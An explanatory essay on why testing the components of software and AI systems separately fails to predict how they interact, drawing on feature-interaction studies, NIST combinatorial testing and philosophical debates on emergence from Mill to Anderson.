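# Why Knowing the Components of a Computing System Does Not Predict How They Interact

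## The claim that knowing the parts is not enough

The components of a computing system affect one another. Transistors switch other transistors on a chip, modules call other modules in a program, and the artificial neurons of a trained network pass numbers to one another. Engineers usually design and test such parts one at a time, because a small part is easier to get right than a large system. Parts that work separately can still form a faulty system, and people who study complex systems have concluded more generally that knowing the parts is necessary for understanding the whole but not enough. Philosophers, safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how significant this claim is.

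A hotel's booking program might have two modules. The stay module takes an arrival date and a number of nights and returns an end date. Its programmer took "end date" to mean the last night of the stay, so for three nights from 3 June it returns 5 June. The billing module takes an arrival date and an end date and counts the nights to charge for. Its programmer took "end date" to mean the morning the guest leaves, so it counts three nights from 3 June to 6 June. Both modules pass every test their programmers wrote, but together they bill a three-night guest for two nights and a one-night guest for none.

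Each module is a component, a part that someone can describe or test by itself. A specification describes what a component must do under stated assumptions about its surroundings. The modules meet at an interface, which consists of the inputs, outputs and assumptions through which components affect one another. In the hotel program, the interface is a date and an assumption about what the date stands for, which neither programmer told the other. Composition is joining components into a larger system in a stated way, here by feeding the stay module's output to the billing module. Both modules do what their programmers specified. The fault is in the interface, so testing either module more thoroughly against its own specification will not reveal it.

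Safety engineers see the same pattern in larger machines. A system can behave unsafely even when every component meets its specification, according to DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. The essay lists missing, incorrect or poorly refined requirements among the most common causes. It also notes that analyzing each part separately can be adequate for simple systems.

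### Two claims, and three kinds of reductionism

The claim is that knowing the parts is necessary for understanding the whole but not sufficient, and these two points need separate evidence.

The claim that knowing the parts is necessary holds only for parts at some suitable level, not at every level below it. Simon (1962) pointed out in *The Architecture of Complexity* that astronomers sometimes treat whole stars or galaxies as elementary, and that some biologists do the same with cells. He added that scientists can usually ignore the inside of a part without trouble if they are careful. Similarly, someone can repair the hotel program without knowing anything about transistors.

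It also matters whether the aim is to predict a system or to understand it. Predicting means stating in advance what the system will do under given conditions. Understanding requires a description that a person can hold in mind and use to explain why the system did one thing and not another, and what would change if somebody altered a part. Either can occur without the other. An engineer may understand every paddle and ball in a lottery machine and still be unable to predict tonight's numbers. Somebody who runs an exact copy of a deterministic program on a second machine can predict all its outputs without understanding any of them. The claim that knowing the parts is necessary is much stronger for understanding than for prediction, because a shopkeeper can predict a working till's totals for years without knowing what is inside it.

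Critics of part-by-part analysis often say they oppose reductionism, a word that covers three views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates the three, and the same distinctions apply to computers.

- Ontological reductionism concerns what exists. An organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions, and a running computer, likewise, of nothing but its physical parts and theirs.
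- Epistemic reductionism concerns explanation. Knowledge of the lower level suffices to derive or explain knowledge of the higher one.
- Methodological reductionism concerns research. Investigators learn most by working at the lowest possible level.

None of these views straightforwardly entails another. A person can accept that a computer is only physical parts, as nearly everyone in this debate does, and still doubt that examining transistors is the right way to study a spreadsheet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a weak form of ontological reductionism is now the default among philosophers and biologists, while epistemic reductionism is the most controversial kind. The claim about parts and wholes is an objection to the views about explanation and method, not to ontological reductionism.

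### What counts as knowing a part

The claim that knowing the parts is not enough faces a dilemma that philosophers of science had worked out by the 1940s in arguments about emergence (when a whole has properties that its parts lack).

If knowing a component includes knowing how it behaves in every possible setting, then anyone who knows the billing module knows what it does when its input comes from a stay module that returns the last night. That person can therefore predict that the bill will be wrong. On this reading, the claim that knowing the parts is not enough is false.

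If knowing a component instead means knowing only how it behaves in isolation, the claim is true but seems too obvious to need an argument. Two 1.5-volt batteries supply 3 volts when wired in series and 1.5 volts when wired in parallel, and studying one battery doesn't show how the two are wired.

The claim should be about the descriptions of components that people actually have, such as test results, data sheets, specifications and source code. Given these and the wiring diagram, people can often predict and explain what the whole system will do. When they can't, the cause may be missing information, missing concepts or the amount of work the derivation takes.

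Descriptions of the parts are incomplete if they omit how the parts behave together. Household bleach and ammonia cleaner can each clean a floor, but when mixed they release toxic chloramine vapour, which nobody would learn by watching either one used alone. The hotel program fails in the same way. A fuller specification would have prevented the failure, but the claim is still not trivial, because the writer of a specification has to guess which facts about the surroundings will matter. Knowing how a component behaves in every setting would remove the need to guess and make the claim false, but brute-force testing cannot provide that knowledge. A module that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need roughly 10<sup>22</sup> years to test them all.

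A few lines of source code can determine a module's response to every input. Someone who has all the code, the wiring and the inputs may therefore have all the information needed to predict how the whole system behaves, but working it out can take too much computation. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but the game has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible positions, too many for any computer to search one by one.

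This difficulty interested Simon, who described a complex system roughly as one with many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way". He argued that inferring the properties of the whole "is not a trivial matter", even given the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. A person could therefore be both a reductionist in principle and a "pragmatic holist". By 1996 he had made the point more bluntly, writing that the inference is often "not even computationally feasible" (quoted in the blog post *Simon on complexity*, 2013). Wimsatt, in *Complexity and Organization*, observed that philosophers and scientists could all agree with Simon's formula and draw quite different lessons from it. A shortage of computing time matters little to someone asking what exists, but it matters to an engineer who has to approve a system by a deadline.

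Concepts are missing when somebody can compute a system's behaviour but has no higher-level description that explains it. A computer given the position of every car on a motorway and a rule for how each driver brakes can reproduce a traffic jam car by car. The output is complete, but it explains very little until somebody notices that the jam can itself be described, in one sentence, as a band of slow traffic that travels backwards while the cars inside it move forwards.

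The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Joint tests and better specifications supply missing information. A faster computer reduces the time a derivation takes, but it doesn't supply a missing fact or concept.

### How the claim entered AI safety

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside brought the claim into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI, in a 2022 series of forum posts. In the third post, *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, they class power grids, cells, societies and deep learning models alike as complex systems, and they draw one central lesson, that reductionism is not enough. Dividing a system into parts, analysing each part and combining the results rests, they argue, on false assumptions. The fullest list of these stands in the fifth post, where Hendrycks and Woodside take it from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The analyst who divides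 and recombines often wrongly assumes that:

- separating the parts leaves the system's properties undistorted;
- each part operates independently;
- a part acts the same alone as it does in the whole;
- no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions affect the parts;
- it is enough to examine interactions two parts at a time.

Checking this list against the hotel program shows that knowing the parts can be misleading even when a system is not very complex. The program has no feedback loop and only one pair of modules to examine, and each module, given the same dates, does exactly what it did in its tests. The program still fails, only because one module depends on the other for its input.

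The list appears among criticisms of transparency research, which tries to make the inner workings of AI models understandable to people. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that they do not necessarily agree with every criticism they collect. Two of the other criticisms also bear on the claim. One is that labeling each of a model's millions of neurons would not necessarily make the model interpretable, which is a case of missing concepts. The other is that a group does not necessarily understand an AI agent just because each member understands one part of it.

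The third post's conclusions are mostly about how to run a research field. It advises researchers to stop looking for the single root cause of an accident and to work on the many factors that contribute to it, such as competitive pressure, safety budgets and above all an organisation's safety culture. It also recommends that the field spread its effort over several lines of research. It predicts that people will not foresee every failure of a neural network by examining its weights or architecture, and that a scaled-up system will not behave like the small one it grew from. This may be good advice, but it does little to help an engineer predict whether two particular components will misbehave together.

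In the comments, one reader similarly complained that they had hoped for an essay on using nonlinear systems to build more stable AI but found a critique of the AI safety community instead. The reader also rejected the central lesson outright, arguing that it mistakes reductionism for linear reductionism, in which the analyst adds up separate effects. One of their counterexamples was epidemic models. In a standard model, the number of new infections each day depends on the number of infected people multiplied by the number still susceptible. The effects don't simply add up, but the modeller can still build the model from facts about individuals and their contacts and compute the epidemic step by step. The reader conceded that such methods may yield only statistical results, which will disappoint anyone who wants certainty.

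The objection is right about linearity, and the slogan "reductionism is not enough" is too strong. But the objection does not solve the problem of missing information. The epidemic model works because somebody measured how readily one person infects another, which is a fact about how people interact.

The claim also entered the field through other work. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from Leveson's lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", and uses it to question research that concentrates on the technical components of an AI system. *Complex systems are hard to control* makes a related argument that the usual engineering concerns of reliability, modularity and redundancy are useful for deep neural networks but leave out the difficulties of controlling a complex adaptive system. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*,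 Hendrycks (2024) teaches students that methods which examine components in isolation fail on complex systems. However, in a dialogue that Ammann published in 2023, *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, one participant began from a strong prior that this style of thinking "is usually a trap".

### The opposing attitude

Many programmers believe that essentially any question about a computer has a comprehensible answer, and that determined exploration will reach it. Nelson Elhage, a software engineer, describes this attitude in *Computers can be understood*. Computers rest on mostly deterministic foundations, and each layer of software behaves mostly reproducibly given the layer beneath. "There is no magic," he writes. A programmer can read the source code of most layers and the manufacturer's manuals for the processor, and can work out much of the rest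 by experiment. Engineers on the Solaris operating system told Elhage that they aimed to find the cause of every crash in its core from a single crash report.

Elhage concedes that no single person understands every layer of a modern web application, from the silicon up. The trickiest bugs often span several layers, and an engineer who looks at only one layer often cannot make sense of them. He once traced a failure on his desktop to a single flipped bit in memory, which took knowledge of the libraries, the operating system, the file system and the hardware. Trying to understand everything can also take more effort than it is worth. Elhage once set out to build a small web service on Amazon's cloud, which would have taken perhaps half an hour with a tutorial, but he insisted on understanding every component first. He gave up with 30 pages of documentation open and a server that returned only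 errors.

Most of this is compatible with the claim that knowing the parts is not enough. The debugging stories support fairly well the idea that knowing the parts is necessary. But they concern failures that had already happened, and tracing a known failure to its cause is usually easier than predicting it from the parts. Elhage himself notes that the more complex and nondeterministic a system is, the harder it is to predict from a few observations.

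His best evidence against pessimism is that learning the concepts behind bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, helped him use it. For years he memorised which patterns of quotation marks worked. Then he read how bash processes a command line, in a fixed order of expansion phases, which gave him a framework that connected the rules and also helped with cases he had never seen. He believes that computer systems generally have some core logic that is smaller than the full list of their behaviours. It was safe to assume this of bash, because people designed the phases and wrote them down, but it is riskier to assume it of a trained neural network, whose internal logic nobody designed.

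## Interaction effects and how often they matter

Part-by-part prediction works when the effects of the parts add up, and engineers can measure how far they do. Suppose an engineer records some number, such as a program's running time, with two optional components switched off, then with each one on alone, then with both on. The separate effect of a component is the change it makes alone. The interaction effect is the part of the joint result that remains after the engineer has added up the separate effects:

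interaction of a and b = f(a and b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither)

Here f is the recorded number. The last term adds the starting value back because f(a) and f(b) each include it, so subtracting both removes it once too often. If the interaction is zero, testing each component alone is enough to predict the result for the pair.

With three components, the engineer also subtracts the interactions of the three pairs, and the remainder is a third-order interaction. The order of an interaction is the number of factors that must be present together for it to appear. *A Mathematical Model of Performance-Relevant Feature Interactions* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2016) extends the formula to any number of on-off options. The result for a configuration (a particular choice of options) is a base value plus one term for every group that can be formed from the options switched on. This equation fits every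 system exactly because it has as many terms as there are configurations, but it helps with prediction only if most terms are close to zero.

Exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is the extreme case. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. When the light is off, flipping either switch alone turns it on (a change of +1), so adding the two effects gives 2 for flipping both. The actual change is 0, so the interaction is −2. Someone who sees both switches can tell whether the light is on, but someone who sees only one learns nothing about the light if the other is equally likely to be up or down. The same is true of someone who sees only nine switches in a ten-switch version of the circuit.

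A large interaction effect shows only that testing the parts separately misses information. Knowing the parts and how they are wired together may still be enough to predict the result, as when an electrician predicts perfectly from a wiring diagram whether a light will be on.

The size of an interaction also depends on the rule for combining effects. If each of two options halves the time of a 100-second job, the job takes 50 seconds with either and perhaps 25 with both. Adding the two savings predicts zero seconds, which leaves an interaction of 25 seconds, but multiplying the effects predicts 25 seconds and leaves no interaction. This supports the forum reader's complaint that Hendrycks and Woodside had mistaken reductionism for linear reductionism, since some interactions disappear under a better rule. The interaction in exclusive-or is harder to remove, because each switch has the opposite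 effect when the other is up.

### Counting the possible interactions

A system of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Each component is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2<sup>n</sup> groups, counting the empty group and the single components.

| Components | Pairs | Triples | Groups of every size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
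| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

A team could test every pair among 100 components in a few weeks. Testing every group, at a million tests a second, would take about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years. That figure counts only possible interactions, though people who doubt part-by-part analysis sometimes rest their case on it. If nearly all of these interactions are zero and the rest involve two or three components, the problem is manageable.

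### Measured interactions in real programs

Siegmund, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Performance via Automated Feature-Interaction Detection*, illustrate the problem with a small database. Its basic version handles 100 transactions a second. Adding a search index raises the speed by 15, and adding the transactions feature, which makes a group of operations succeed or fail together, lowers it by 10. Summing these effects gives a predicted speed of 105 with both features. The measured speed is 110, so the interaction is +5. The transactions feature lowers the speed by 10 in the basic database but by only 5 in one with an index.

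Their method finds such interactions without looking at the source code. It first measures how much each option adds, both in the smallest configuration that allows it and in one with nearly every other option switched on. In the example, the index adds 15 in the smaller configuration and 20 in the larger one. Encryption adds 20 in both, so the method can exclude it from the search. This step takes at most four measurements per option.

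Next, Siegmund and colleagues find out which of the remaining options interact with each other. They start with pairs because they assume that most interactions involve two options. They then test a triple only if at least two of its three pairs interact. Finally, they look for more triples around "hot-spot" options, which interact with unusually many others.

They tried this on six programs: three databases (the C and Java versions of Berkeley DB, and SQLite), the Apache web server, the LLVM compiler and the x264 video encoder. For five of the six, they compared each prediction with a measurement by running every configuration that affected the benchmark, which took over 60 days on several computers. SQLite has almost four million configurations, so they checked 100 random ones.

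| Program | Error, options only | Error, with pairs | Error, full method | Share of configurations measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley DB (C) | 44.1% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Berkeley DB (Java) | 17.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 40.5% |
| Apache | 14.9% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 74.5% |
| SQLite | 7.8% | 9.3% | 7.0% | under 0.1% |
| LLVM | 7.8% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| x264 | 29.6% | 17.9% | 5.1% | 7.7% |

Adding up the separate effects gave predictions that were about 80% accurate on average. Including interactions between pairs raised this to 91%, and the full method reached 95%, about as accurate as a single measurement.

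The error varied widely between programs. For LLVM and SQLite, simple addition was within 8%. For the C version of Berkeley DB it was off by 44%, and 14 interacting pairs, out of at most 153 possible ones, accounted for nearly all of the error. The number of interactions is a poor guide to how much they matter, since LLVM had 27 interacting pairs and including them barely changed the result. In x264, pairs were not enough, and including four further interactions cut the error from 17.9% to 5.1%.

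The Apache result is less impressive than it looks because the full method measured 143 of the 192 configurations, leaving only 49 to predict. Individual predictions can be poor even when the average error is small. The errors for x264 average 5.1% but have a standard deviation of 15.1%.

Siegmund and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their model treats effects as additive. The search would miss two interactions that cancel each other, such as +4 and −4, and it doesn't cover interactions among more than three options. Each set of predictions holds for only one workload, so a new workload requires new measurements, although the researchers expect many of the same options to still interact.

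*SNAPPerf* (Lbath, Amini and Okun, 2026) trained a neural network on about 29 million artificial configurable systems. Given a few measured configurations of a real program, the network predicts the rest without further training. On 12 real systems with 39,866 measured configurations, its median error was 2.80%, compared with 4.72% for the best earlier method and 46.03% for linear regression, which adds up the separate effects of each option. Interactions probably explain much of linear regression's larger error, but not necessarily all of it, because linear regression also misses nonlinear effects of a single numeric option, such as the number of threads.

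Lbath and colleagues designed their artificial systems so that a few options and interactions dominate. A network trained only on these systems predicted real programs better than the previous best method in 57 of 60 comparisons, which is indirect evidence that a few options and interactions dominate in real programs too. They haven't yet tested which features of the artificial systems account for this result. The network also makes some large errors, with a mean error of 9.8%, and every method they tried did badly on SQLite.

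These predictions hold only while the program and its environment stay the same. *Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming a static environment. Lbath and colleagues warn that a software update or new hardware may change how options interact, so engineers have to measure again.

Knowing how the modules connect can also help to predict performance. Gheibi, Kästner and Jamshidi (2025), in *Hardness, Structural Knowledge, and Opportunity*, generated artificial modular systems and varied their structure. Performance was harder to model when there were more modules or more options in each module. The density of the links between options, within and between modules, made almost no difference. Knowing the order in which modules run consistently helped to rank configurations from fast to slow, but it significantly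 improved predictions of the actual performance values only for the harder systems. Gheibi and colleagues caution that real software may have hidden dependencies that their artificial systems lack.

In the performance studies, a few interactions, mostly among two or three options, explain most of the difference between a program's measured performance and the sum of its options' individual effects. But the methods in these studies all rely on tests of the complete program, not of isolated parts. They run the program in some configurations, between 3% and 22% of them in SNAPPerf's evaluation, and use the results to predict its speed in others.

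### How many factors a failure needs

A 5% error in predicting a program's speed is often harmless, but a failure can be serious even if it occurs in only one configuration in a million. Anyone who thinks interactions rarely matter therefore needs separate evidence about failures. The strongest evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where researchers began in 1999 to count how many conditions it takes to trigger real software failures.

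Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails when two factors combine: its power is on "High" and its timer is set to 20 minutes. They counted the factors needed to trigger the failures in 329 error reports from a large system that NASA was developing to store and analyse scientific data.

An earlier study of medical devices used recall notices. One described a single-factor failure, in which a user could set a carbon dioxide alarm above its upper limit without the alarm sounding. Another described a ventilator that could fail when two factors combined, an altitude setting of 0 metres and a flow below 2.2 litres a minute.

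*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) compiles the results for six kinds of software. Its table gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger by combining no more than a given number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
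| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

In every row, one or two factors account for more than half of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. The collision-avoidance figures are weaker evidence because researchers planted those faults. Denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, tended to need even fewer factors. In a separate count of 3,045 of them, 93% needed one factor and none needed more than three. NIST still reports having seen no failure that involved more than six factors.

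One plausible explanation is that programmers seldom write conditions that depend on many variables. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 branching conditions, which determine which of two paths a program takes, in aircraft software. About 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two, although one depended on 19. This explanation is only partial, because the failures in most of the other software depended on more factors than these branches did.

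### Covering arrays

If every failure in a system depends on at most t factors, testing every combination of values for any t factors will trigger them all. A covering array is a table that does this in relatively few tests. Each column is a factor and each row is a test, and for any t columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row.

Three on-off switches have eight possible settings, but four tests cover all the pairs:

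| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

These tests cover all four combinations of settings for every pair of switches. But they never turn on all three switches at once, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

The savings from testing pairs instead of every combination grow quickly with the size of the system. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a manufacturing system with 20 controls that have 10 settings each. It has 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, yet fewer than 200 tests cover every pair of settings. The 20 controls form 190 pairs with 100 joint settings each, so there are 19,000 pairs of settings to cover, and every test covers 190 of them. At least 100 tests are necessary, because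 each test covers only one of the 100 joint settings of any two controls. Good software gets reasonably close to that minimum.

The number of tests needed to cover all groups of t factors generally grows in proportion to v<sup>t</sup> log n, for n factors with v values each. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests. For 34 on-off options, 33 tests cover every triple, while testing every combination would take about 17 billion. Adding values or covering larger groups requires many more tests. For the system with 20 controls, covering all groups of four takes roughly 20,000 tests, and all groups of six at least a million. The tester also needs a way to know the correct result of each test, which can be as much work as writing the program.

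Testers can try combinations of a system's configuration settings as well as its inputs, and they can count the combinations of an AI system's models, tools and permissions in the same way. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but says they don't guarantee finding every defect.

### From failure counts to components

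The failure counts are good evidence that low-order testing is worth doing, but much weaker evidence that components rarely interact in complicated ways, mainly because most of the factors in these studies are input values and settings, not components.

The number of factors in a failure can be higher or lower than the number of components involved. A single module may contain an instruction that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, so the failure involves two factors but one component. In the hotel program, the fault lies between two modules, but a stay of any length triggers it. It is one of the simplest failures by NIST's method of counting, and the first test that runs the modules together will find it, although testing them separately never will.

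The 2004 study, for example, counts the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a one-factor failure, because the only condition needed was a higher horizontal velocity than that of the earlier Ariane 4. The failure was therefore easy to trigger once the whole system was in use, but this doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted it from tests of the parts.

Covering arrays also do not cover timing, because they treat a test as a set of values rather than a sequence of events. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. It can miss race conditions, which are faults that appear only under certain timings of processes running at the same time. NIST researchers have also developed arrays that cover the order of events, but testing every ordering of a few chosen events does not cover every possible timing.

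Results from train-control software are less encouraging. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020) generated tests for 37 programs that Bombardier Transportation used in trains, and measured how many deliberately inserted faults the tests caught. They expected the tests to catch more than 90%. On average, tests of all pairs caught 52%, all triples 57% and all groups of four about 60%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

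Ahmed and colleagues describe the result as surprising and inconsistent with the NIST findings. They point out that such programs depend on the right values arriving at the right time, and that their tests left out timing. The injected faults may also differ from the mistakes programmers make. The testers may also have chosen the wrong values, since an array can cover only the values put into it. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but it does show that covering all groups of four guarantees little when the list of factors is incomplete.

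The NIST counts also include only failures that somebody discovered and described well enough to analyse. Of the reports on 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 contained enough information. Simple failures are more likely to be discovered because they occur more often. If each factor has ten equally likely settings, a failure that needs two particular settings will occur in about one use in a hundred, while one that needs six will occur in about one in a million. Some complicated failures may therefore never have been recorded.

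Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that testing and use remove the easy failures first, so the remaining ones take more factors to trigger. Network security products already in use fit this pattern, since a single factor triggered only 17% of their failures. But failures in medical devices, which were also in use, were as easy to trigger as those in NASA's unfinished database.

The best way to avoid this bias is to test every configuration, which is occasionally possible. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, did so for JHipster, which generates the starting code of a web application from options such as the type of database and the login method. They tried to build and run all 26,257 configurations, which took eight person-months of preparation and four nights on 80 machines. Of these, 35.7% failed to compile, build or run. Six interactions, each involving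 at most four options, explained most of the failures.

This is strong support for the NIST pattern in one program, because it doesn't depend on which failures users happened to notice. However, the study would not have revealed applications that ran but gave wrong answers. It also shows that a low-order interaction can affect many configurations, such as a fault that needs two particular on-off options, which will affect about a quarter of them if the options are independent. A developer who knows that most interactions are simple still doesn't know which ones exist. JHipster's developers routinely tested 12 configurations, and those tests found none of the six faults, which took the project's community several weeks to discover and fix.

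## Emergence and prediction in principle

JHipster's developers did not know about its six faults, but someone with the source code and enough patience could have worked them out. Philosophers have long asked whether some systems would behave in ways that even a person who knew every part and how the parts connect could not predict. They discuss such cases as "emergence," and the answer depends heavily on which of the word's several meanings they use.

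### Effects that add and effects that do not

John Stuart Mill divided joint effects into two kinds in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). In the first kind, the joint effect is the sum of the separate ones. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Mill counted subtraction as a sort of addition, so the first kind also includes a stream filling a reservoir while a drain empties it, even if the water level never changes.

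In the second kind, the separate effects stop and different ones replace them. For example, hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, in which Mill could find no trace of either gas's properties. The word "emergent" dates from 1875, when Lewes used it for effects of this second kind, according to Hilbert and Sartenaer's *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*.

Mill's first kind covers cases where the interaction effect is zero. But a non-additive effect can still be easy to predict, like that of the two switches on the staircase light. Mill allowed for this when he argued that chemistry could still become a deductive science, because some undiscovered fixed rule might relate a compound's properties to those of its elements. Dalton's law of definite proportions already gave such a rule for quantities.

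### Broad's archangel

The British philosopher C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, defined emergence more strictly. The behaviour of a whole made of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes with a different kind of arrangement. Broad accepted that the parts and their arrangement fix the behaviour, since the same parts in the same arrangement always behave alike, but he held that nobody could deduce emergent behaviour without having observed a whole of that kind.

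His argument starts from two bathroom taps. Someone who has measured how much water each tap delivers alone will expect the two together to deliver the sum. But if both taps draw on the same pipe, less may flow from each, and if one runs hot and the other cold, the volume changes when the water mixes. A prediction therefore needs a law of composition, a rule for combining the separate behaviours, which can't be learned by studying the parts one at a time.

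Physicists had found a simple law of composition for motion and tested it on many kinds of wholes. A person who had never seen a clock could predict how one would behave from a description of its springs and wheels. Chemists had no such general law, so they had to examine silver chloride itself to learn its properties. Studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds was not enough.

Broad distinguished emergence from mere difficulty of calculation. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could perform any calculation and see atoms. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. This is strong emergence, in which the behaviour of a whole does not follow from its parts and their arrangement even in principle. A faster computer, a better concept or a fuller description of the parts would not make that behaviour predictable.

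Some of Broad's critics objected that we also learn how billiard balls collide only by observing collisions, so the laws of motion are no different from the laws of chemistry. Broad had largely conceded this, since he held that every law of composition comes from experience. He distinguished mechanics from chemistry because one law covered all of mechanics, while each chemical compound seemed to need its own.

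### What quantum mechanics did to the examples

Physicists began to supply the missing law almost at once. In 1927 Heitler and London calculated the properties of the hydrogen molecule from quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. The same theory now yields fairly accurate bond strengths and other measurable properties for many molecules. Even philosophers who doubt that chemistry reduces to physics accept this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*. Silver chloride therefore no longer seems to need a law of its own.

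Physicists can still solve the Schrödinger equation exactly only for hydrogen and other systems with a single electron. For everything else they approximate, usually by treating the atomic nuclei as fixed in positions they choose partly from what chemists already know about the molecule. Scerri (2024) also points out, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, that two compounds with the same atoms in different structures have identical Hamiltonians. The Hamiltonian is the expression for total energy from which a quantum calculation starts, and it does not by itself show which structure a sample has. For example, acetone and propionaldehyde, a pair that Broad mentions, both contain three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen.

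This helps Broad less than it might seem, because his archangel can see how the atoms are arranged. Given that arrangement, quantum mechanics predicts much of what Broad thought might be impossible to predict.

Historians disagree about whether quantum mechanics is why philosophers gave up on emergence. McLaughlin argued in 1992 that the movement ended because of quantum mechanics, not because of a philosophical mistake. Hilbert and Sartenaer reply that philosophers had attacked the idea as incoherent and unsupported, and that many scientists of the time thought quantum mechanics favoured it. For example, Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1933 that biology must take the existence of life as an elementary fact. Hilbert and Sartenaer do not challenge McLaughlin's separate claim that the doctrine of emergence is false.

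The chemical examples are a reason to be cautious about treating present failures of prediction as permanent. Broad was right to hedge them with phrases such as "so far as we know at present". Nobody can now predict a trained neural network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers that set how strongly its neurons affect one another), but that is poor evidence that nobody ever could. Still, chemists had made great progress before 1925 by studying compounds directly, and they would have been foolish to wait for a general law.

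One of Broad's examples has held up better. He thought the archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but not how it would smell. This is a puzzle about experience, so it gives no reason to expect a system's behaviour to be unpredictable.

### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The physicist Philip Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, defended higher-level science without giving up reductionism. His argument runs as follows.

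1. All ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws. Anderson accepts this fully.
2. Many scientists infer that anyone who knows these laws could start from them and reconstruct everything else. Anderson calls this the constructionist hypothesis.
3. The inference is invalid. Being able to trace a phenomenon back to the laws doesn't give anyone the ability to get from the laws to the phenomenon.
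4. The constructionist hypothesis also fails in practice, because large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would expect by extrapolating from a few.
5. Each level of science therefore needs its own laws and concepts, and finding them is as fundamental as particle physics.

Most of the article supports the fourth step. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The laws of physics are the same for the upright pyramid and the inverted one, and the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second. A state of the molecule that doesn't change with time has to be an equal mixture of the two orientations, with the same symmetry as the laws.

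Heavier molecules invert more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate, and nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never turn into their mirror images. In some crystals the equivalent change would take longer than the age of the universe. A large object can therefore stay asymmetric even though the laws that govern it are symmetric. Physicists call this broken symmetry. Someone who knew the laws but had studied only ammonia would probably guess wrong about such a crystal.

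Anderson's strongest example is superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance. Physicists knew every fundamental law needed to explain it 30 years before anyone explained it.

That delay is good evidence for the third step, but it is evidence about people. It ended when physicists found the right concepts, and their explanation used the laws they already had. Anderson makes the bolder claim that deriving the shape of an atomic nucleus from the laws is impossible, because it would mean solving a problem with infinitely many bodies and then applying the answer to a finite one. Physicists do need the infinite case to define such shapes and states sharply. But a nucleus and a crystal both have finitely many particles, and a powerful enough computer could follow them all without using that definition. Its output would be correct and would contain no concept of a crystal.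 Anderson's argument is therefore about missing concepts and the difficulty of derivation, and it does not rule out prediction by Broad's archangel. Anderson also doubted that what holds for crystals has a useful parallel in biology and culture, so it is uncertain how much his examples show about software.

### Weak emergence, and why computers are a hard case for the strong kind

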